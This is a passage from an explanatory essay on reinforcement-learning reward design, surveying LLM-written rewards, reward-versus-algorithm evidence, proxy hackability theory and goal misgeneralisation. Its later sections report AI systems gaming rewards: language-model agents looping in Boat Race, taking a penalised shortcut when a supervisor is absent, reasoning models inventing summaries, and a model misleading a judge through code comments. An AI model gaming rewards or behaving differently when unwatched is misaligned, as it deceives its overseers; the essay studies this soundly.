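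1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains an agent with each function that runs.
3. A fitness function F, supplied with the task, scores the agents.
4. The program keeps the best reward function and writes a report on it, listing the values of F and of each reward term at several points in training.
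5. GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 revised functions.

The report shows GPT-4, for instance, that one reward term never changes or that another outweighs the rest. Removing the individual terms from the report reduced the average score across nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, not games. They report that it outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of them, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and in their detailed results Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24.

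The PPO settings had been tuned to the experts' rewards, which made the comparison fair to the experts in one respect. But Eureka's first attempts were worse than the expert rewards, and it improved by testing many candidates. It could try up to 400 reward functions per task, over five searches of five rounds each.

This is practical in a simulator that trains agents quickly. In the *Pokémon Red* experiments by Pleines and colleagues, one training run took about 36 hours, so a single search with 80 candidates would take 120 days if they were trained one after another. Results also varied so much between runs with the same reward that the winner of a round might just have been lucky.

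### Results in games, and how the systems chose a reward

The most demanding game result is in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that wrote rewards for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* from text instructions alone. Agents trained on these rewards were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compared the trained agents and selected one, and people then gave feedback on that agent.

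Smaller games show more clearly what such systems contribute. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for PPO agents in grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with the sparse reward alone, and in 97.6% with shaping rewards revised over up to three rounds of short test runs. On KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door, revision raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

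Some of the first-draft reward functions gave bonuses that agents could keep collecting, and others relied on wrong assumptions about the game's data or actions. On LavaGap, an easier task, agents trained with the sparse reward succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for the first drafts and 54% for the revised rewards.

Much of the improvement may have come from the list of common faults that Wang and colleagues gave the revising model, rather than from testing. When the prompt for the first draft included the same advice and a full description of the game, revision made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

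Their experiments also show how much the reward can matter when the learning algorithm stays the same. On DoorKey-8×8, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions written by the same model, but 0.3 points across training runs with the same function. In a Eureka run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. With equal amounts of PPO training, the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

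The systems differ in how they decide which reward to keep.

| System | What decides |
|---|---|
| Eureka | A task score written in advance |
| *Gran Turismo 7* system | A vision-language model's preferences, then human feedback |
| Wang and colleagues | Success rate in short test runs, used to decide when to stop revising |
| REvolve | Human preferences |
| RDA | A vision-language model's rating of task completion, based on images |

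*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related search in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code connecting grid games to PPO. Candidates had to reach a success rate of 1% to 5% in a short run before full training. The language model cost only about $3 to $11 per search, but choosing the best candidate still requires a measure of success.

### What the designer still decides

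Even human judges need instructions, which can resemble a reward function in words. Christiano and colleagues told people judging the one-legged robot that moving right came first and that height was only a tiebreaker. For *Enduro*, they defined different tasks in the same game by changing the instructions. In one task the agent had to overtake as many cars as possible, and in another it had to stay level with them.

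The wording of a prompt plays the same role for a language model. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the trained agent collected 106% more gold. This makes the method easy to steer, but a designer can't necessarily predict the agent's behaviour by reading the prompt. When they reworded the standard prompt for the Oracle task while keeping almost the same meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead of hallucinating.

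The designer must also choose the metric, F, that selects the winning reward, and the search will exploit any faults in that metric. If Eureka used the *CoastRunners* score as F, it would keep whichever reward taught the boat to score the most points by circling in the lagoon. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with rewards selected by F and once with rewards revised according to a person's written comments. Most of the 20 people who were shown videos of both preferred the second runner, although it was slower.

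*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found the same problem in newer systems. Of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl in a humanoid simulator, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two of the researchers rated all nine as unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the benchmark itself was at fault. In another simulator, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

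Replacing the score with a judge who watches the agent doesn't necessarily solve this. The two researchers' ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), where a viewer can see whether a button is down. The correlation was only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks, partly because video doesn't show force and makes speed hard to judge. If people struggle to judge force and speed from video, a vision-language model probably will too, so the designer has to provide those measurements.

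Designers can also withhold information from the judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

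## What a better learning algorithm can and cannot fix

Practitioners who call the reward harder than the algorithm may mean any of three things:

- Changing the reward alters an agent's results more than changing the algorithm does.
- Writing the reward takes more human work.
- Better algorithms don't remove the faults in a reward.

These claims need separate tests, because an algorithm could double an agent's score and still leave every fault in its reward untouched.

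### One reward, several algorithms

The *Sonic* benchmark shows how much the algorithm matters when the reward stays nearly the same. Nichol and colleagues gave each method one million steps on each of 11 test levels, or about 18.5 hours of play per level. The score is the average reward over all episodes in that time, so poor early attempts lower a slow learner's score. A perfect score would be 10,000.

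| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, trained on other levels first | 2,969 |
| PPO, trained on other levels first | 3,128 |
| Humans | 7,438 |

JERK has no neural network. It tries moves using a simple rule, stores the button sequences that earned the most reward, and replays the best ones more and more often. The benchmark randomly delays some button presses, so the same sequence can earn different rewards, and JERK keeps a running average for each sequence. Nichol and colleagues think it beat PPO because it has perfect memory and explores in a way that suits the game.

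Like DQN, which it extends, Rainbow stores past play and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO discards each batch after a few passes. In this test, PPO collected 8,192 steps per cycle, so a million steps allowed only about 122 cycles. That may explain much of Rainbow's lead, which would probably shrink in a longer test.

Training PPO on other levels first more than doubled its score on the test levels, with the same reward and algorithm. This pretraining ran for hundreds of millions of steps, but gains on the test levels stopped after about 50 million.

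People played each level for only an hour, after two hours of practice on other levels, and still scored more than twice as much as the best agent. The algorithm isn't responsible for the whole gap. A distance reward gives an agent no hint about when to turn back, while people know that a closed door probably has a switch somewhere. PPO and Rainbow also trained on the new-maximum reward described earlier, and Nichol and colleagues don't report scores without it, so the benchmark can't show whether changing the reward or the algorithm made the larger difference.

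According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted agents to a public competition over two months, and the company tested the best on 11 new levels. The winner scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, compared with 4,070 for PPO pretrained on other levels. But the winning team had also added a reward for reaching new screens, used colour images and allowed more button combinations, so its 15% gain didn't come from the algorithm alone.

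The runner-up's result is more informative. OpenAI lists only changes to Rainbow's settings and network for this team, and they raised the score by 27%, from 3,498 to 4,446.

### Details in the code

An algorithm's name is a poor guide to how well it will work. Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which uses more computation to limit each update. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that the core algorithm doesn't need, such as shrinking the step size during training and setting the network's initial weights in a particular way. The researchers ran both algorithms with and without such additions on three simulated walking robots, training at least 80 agents for each result.

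| Task | TRPO, plain | TRPO, with additions | PPO, plain | PPO, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Without the additions, PPO and TRPO score about the same on the first two tasks. On every task, the largest effect of the additions is bigger than the largest effect of switching algorithms. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions scores 28% higher than the usual PPO. If a developer replaces PPO with another algorithm and sees an improvement, it may come from details that would have helped PPO just as much.

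Two of the nine additions scale and clip the reward. They are part of the algorithm's code, but they change the reward values the designer set, so the reward and the algorithm are harder to separate than people in the debate assume.

The additions also make PPO hard to rebuild. A 2022 blog post, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, lists details needed to reproduce PPO's published results and warns that starting from scratch can be daunting. It reproduces the results but doesn't measure what each detail contributes. Programmers face the same problem when they use PPO to train chatbots on human preferences. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, examined OpenAI's original code for this kind of training and again found important details that programmers often overlook.

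### Which change has the larger effect?

In the *Sonic* benchmark, switching from PPO to Rainbow nearly doubled the score. In the *Pokémon Red* experiment, multiplying one reward term by ten reduced the agent's success against Brock from 99% to 4%. The reward change had a much larger effect, but the comparison isn't fair because the *Pokémon Red* experiment deliberately unbalanced a working reward, while the *Sonic* benchmark compared algorithms that all worked. Damaging the algorithm can hurt performance just as much. When Schulman and colleagues removed every limit on PPO's updates, its average score on the robot tasks fell from 0.82 to −0.39.

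A fair test would combine many sensible rewards with many sensible algorithms. Even then, the answer might not be a single number. Suppose two rewards and two algorithms produce these success rates:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 90% | 10% |
| Reward B | 20% | 80% |

The best combination of reward and algorithm succeeds nine times as often as the worst, even though both rewards average 50% and the algorithms average 55% and 45%. This gap doesn't appear in the averages because how well each reward works depends on which algorithm is used with it.

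Booth and colleagues tested 107 reward functions with several algorithms, and the reward rankings hardly agreed from one algorithm to another. Their experiment comes closest to the fair test, though it covers one small grid world and ranks rewards more carefully than it compares algorithms.

Changing the reward can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. But the available experiments can't establish that the reward usually matters more than the algorithm, because they rarely vary both.

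### Which takes more work?

None of the studies cited so far recorded how many hours people spent on the reward versus the algorithm, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The best argument that designing the reward is harder than the algorithm is that programmers can share an algorithm. Once somebody has written the 37 implementation details of PPO into a library, thousands of others can use them without reading the code. But a new game usually needs a new reward, and a designer can't download one that accounts for where that game's keys and bosses are. Most practitioners also write rewards by trial and error, which takes many training runs.

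An algorithm from a library still needs settings that suit the game, and finding them can take as long as designing the reward. Several of the best contest entries were mainly tuned versions of existing algorithms. The OpenAI Five team chose its reward terms at the start and changed them little afterwards, while training the full system took ten months. In the longer *Pokémon Red* project, the worst delay happened because copies of the agent were scattered across different parts of the game, a problem with how the developers organised training.

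Anyone who studies this in future would also have to decide how to count debugging. When a run fails, the developer often doesn't know whether the reward, the settings or a programming error caused it, as with the stuck fire button in *Contra*. A day spent finding the cause counts as work on neither the reward nor the algorithm. The claim about human work may well be true for people who use a standard library on an unfamiliar game, but for now it rests on their experience.

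### Stronger agents with the same faulty reward

More direct evidence supports the remaining claim, that better algorithms don't remove the faults in a reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different strength on the same proxy reward and measured how they scored on a true reward not used in training.

They used four simulations, in which the agent controlled some of the cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. PPO trained the traffic and epidemic agents, and other algorithms trained the rest.

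The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured only part of the road. To make agents stronger, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
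| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Health counts too little | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth flight counts too little | No |
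| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes |

A stronger agent can do worse when the reward is average speed. In one task, cars had to join a busy highway from a side road. Smaller networks let them merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars they controlled before the junction so that the more numerous highway cars could drive freely.

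Suppose 20 cars have to cover 3 km, and the proxy is their average speed. If one car merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25 and every trip takes 120 seconds. If that car instead waits for 1,000 seconds while the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second, the average speed during the wait rises to 28.5, but the average trip takes 150 seconds because the waiting car arrives about a quarter of an hour later.

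A network too small to find the trick drives well under the speed proxy, so a designer who tested only small agents would have approved it. Pan and colleagues also found that a positive correlation between proxy and true reward didn't prevent the problem. In most of their cases, the two rewards still rose and fell together across episodes, even in agents whose true reward had dropped.

Other ways of strengthening the agent had similar effects. Traffic agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward as before but less true reward. In *Riverraid*, with the proxy that undervalued smooth flight, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks hadn't lowered the true reward with that proxy, so a "No" in the table doesn't show that the proxy was safe.

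Stronger agents did not always make things worse in these experiments. In one *Riverraid* experiment, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points than their shooting alone would suggest. In the insulin experiment, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only if the true reward reflects a patient who cares more about cost than risk.

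The researchers deliberately chose the faults, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong. A larger network is also only one kind of improvement. PPO itself could get better at finding distant rewards without getting better at exploiting small loopholes, though nobody has shown how to do this.

### When can't a proxy be hacked?

Skalse and colleagues approached the problem without any particular algorithm. They showed, as mentioned earlier, that almost no proxy is unhackable if the agent can choose any policy. In symbols, two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

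J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. The rewards are unhackable if no such pair exists, and ties don't count as a disagreement.

Three ways of driving in a racing game illustrate the first part of their argument. The proxy reward below ranks them correctly but overvalues a slow finish.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0 |
| Finish slowly | 6 | 9 |
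| Finish fast | 10 | 10 |
| Finish fast 70% of the time, crash 30% | 7 | 7 |

The two rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. The risky driver in the last row ranks above a slow finish under the true reward (7 against 6) but below it under the proxy (7 against 9). If the proxy return for a slow finish were 8 or 7, the rankings would still differ for a driver who took a slightly different risk. The proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does only if that return is 6.

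The risky driver has to decide at the start of each race and stick to the decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Small changes to the policy move these counts in every available direction, and two different weighted sums will disagree about some of those directions.

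The theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that rarely act at random both meet this condition, so a designer can't avoid the theorem by considering only one of those sets. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

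If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful, different and unhackable proxy can exist, as with the first three rows of the table. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always exists if at least two policies have different counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the counts do not all lie on one straight line. With just two policies of unequal value, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses their order.

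Even in a small task, few simpler rewards are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards it for only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, which are worth more together. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the first two rooms above the third even though they are worth only 2.5 together.

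The theorem doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so no improvement to PPO can make a hackable proxy unhackable. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will find the bad policies, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. In the racing example, finishing fast is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly does what the designer wants. A weaker agent might learn the slow finish instead, and a better algorithm would help in that case.

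*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict. That definition compares the trained agent's true reward with that of a base policy. The racing proxy passes this test, but the traffic proxy would fail if the cars that never merge made journeys longer than they are with ordinary drivers.

Almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, so Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies the agent can use or how hard training optimises the proxy. Either limit deliberately gives up some of the algorithm's power. Stopping the *Riverraid* training early would have been one such limit.

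### A correct reward and the wrong habit

Some agents fail even though the reward is correct and the algorithm has maximised it. In *CoinRun*, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right during ordinary training. Agents learned to get past enemies and obstacles and collected the coin reliably.

Researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, as if the reward had been for forward progress. Their value function also reacted much more strongly to the wall at the end than to the coin.

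On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" produce the same actions and the same return, so neither PPO nor a better algorithm could distinguish them. Changing the size of the coin reward wouldn't help either, so the designer has to change the levels. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them seems to have cut this failure to roughly a third, although more agents then died or got stuck.

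The same thing happened in a maze with keys and chests, where agents earned a reward for opening a chest and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still took detours to collect keys they didn't need.

In other cases, the fault is in the game program. Pan and colleagues report that some *Riverraid* agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. The stationary plane couldn't crash and didn't need to shoot, so it earned a high reward for peaceful survival. They also mention a game of hide-and-seek in which hiders learned to leave the playing area and run away from the seekers forever. The *StarCraft* units that left their area so that the built-in program would fight for them exploited a similar flaw.

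A designer can repair such gaps by adding a penalty or by fixing the program. Putting a wall around the hide-and-seek arena is simpler than adding a reward term, and it can't upset the balance between the other terms. A better learning algorithm searches for bugs more thoroughly. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

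### Language models in small test worlds

The agents so far started with no knowledge of their game. A language model might do better, since it was trained on text about boat races and could infer that the goal is to finish. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017. Each environment returns an observed reward, and also a hidden score for the designer's purpose where the two differ.

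The researchers turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt contained the grid, the model's identity on it and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps and saw a history of four steps.

They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function, instead of PPO. GRPO runs a group of episodes from the same start, four in this case, and makes the actions in the better episodes more likely.

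In two environments, the reward did not match the purpose. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, but the purpose is to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts the penalty.

| Model | Boat Race: observed | Boat Race: hidden | Absent Supervisor: observed | Absent Supervisor: hidden |
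|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no extra training | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | about 22 | near 0 | about 25 | about 10, in two of three runs |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after GRPO | about 22 | near 0 | about 40 | about 25 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, even after its reasoning described the oscillation. Models of every size trained with GRPO learned the same loop.

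Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to poor exploration, because training never produced a full lap to learn from. If all four episodes in a group are loops, GRPO can only favour the best loop. But the reward also contributed to the problem. The model that completed laps earned 24.1 and the loop earned about 22, so an agent that had tried both would have had little reason to prefer the laps.

Exploration can't be the whole explanation in Absent Supervisor either. When the supervisor is away, the short route earns more under the reward as written, so the reward would not favor the safe route even if the agent discovered it. The larger model had a higher hidden score, but at both sizes the hidden score was about 15 points below the observed reward.

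The researchers tried several repairs to the training method:

- Giving credit to single steps instead of whole episodes led to the same result in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut there but didn't prevent it.
- A history of ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the models produce nonsense.

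Telling a model the goal worked better than any of these. Without extra training, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt asked it to complete laps. The Thinking version scored more than twice as high without being told the goal, so the benefit of a clear goal is limited by the model's ability to carry it out.

An agent can also score well by accident. In a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect.

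Training sometimes worked well when the observed reward matched the purpose of the task. All model sizes improved in an environment whose layout changes between training and testing. In another environment, set on an island, most of the trained models walked into the water, which ended the episode and avoided further time penalties. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs of the same size didn't.

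The trained models were small, and the longest runs with the 14-billion-parameter model stopped before learning had levelled off. Larger models trained for longer may explore better, but a different set of tests suggests that they would still exploit bad instructions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks outside games in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want, such as inventing a summary of a missing article.

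In each of four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems exploited the tasks more often than the earlier version, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the increase was much larger in coding tasks than in others. Some of it may reflect ability, since the earlier models had trouble making progress in the harder tasks and so couldn't reach the exploit. If so, a better learning algorithm could also make an agent more likely to find and exploit flaws in its reward.

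### Where the algorithm is the right thing to fix

When the reward ranks behaviour correctly, a stronger search is what the designer needs. In Go, the reward is winning. Dharna and colleagues recount that in 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move that broke a rule of thumb players learn as children. Spectators suspected that the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game, and professionals now study such ideas. The same kind of search found the lagoon in *CoastRunners*, because it can't distinguish a brilliant move from a loophole when both earn more reward.

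The evidence suggests that better algorithms leave reward faults in place, but it doesn't show that they always make those faults worse. Larger networks caused no drop in true reward for four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested. A designer who switches to a better algorithm should still expect to test the reward again, because the old agent may have behaved well only because it wasn't skilled enough to exploit the reward's faults.
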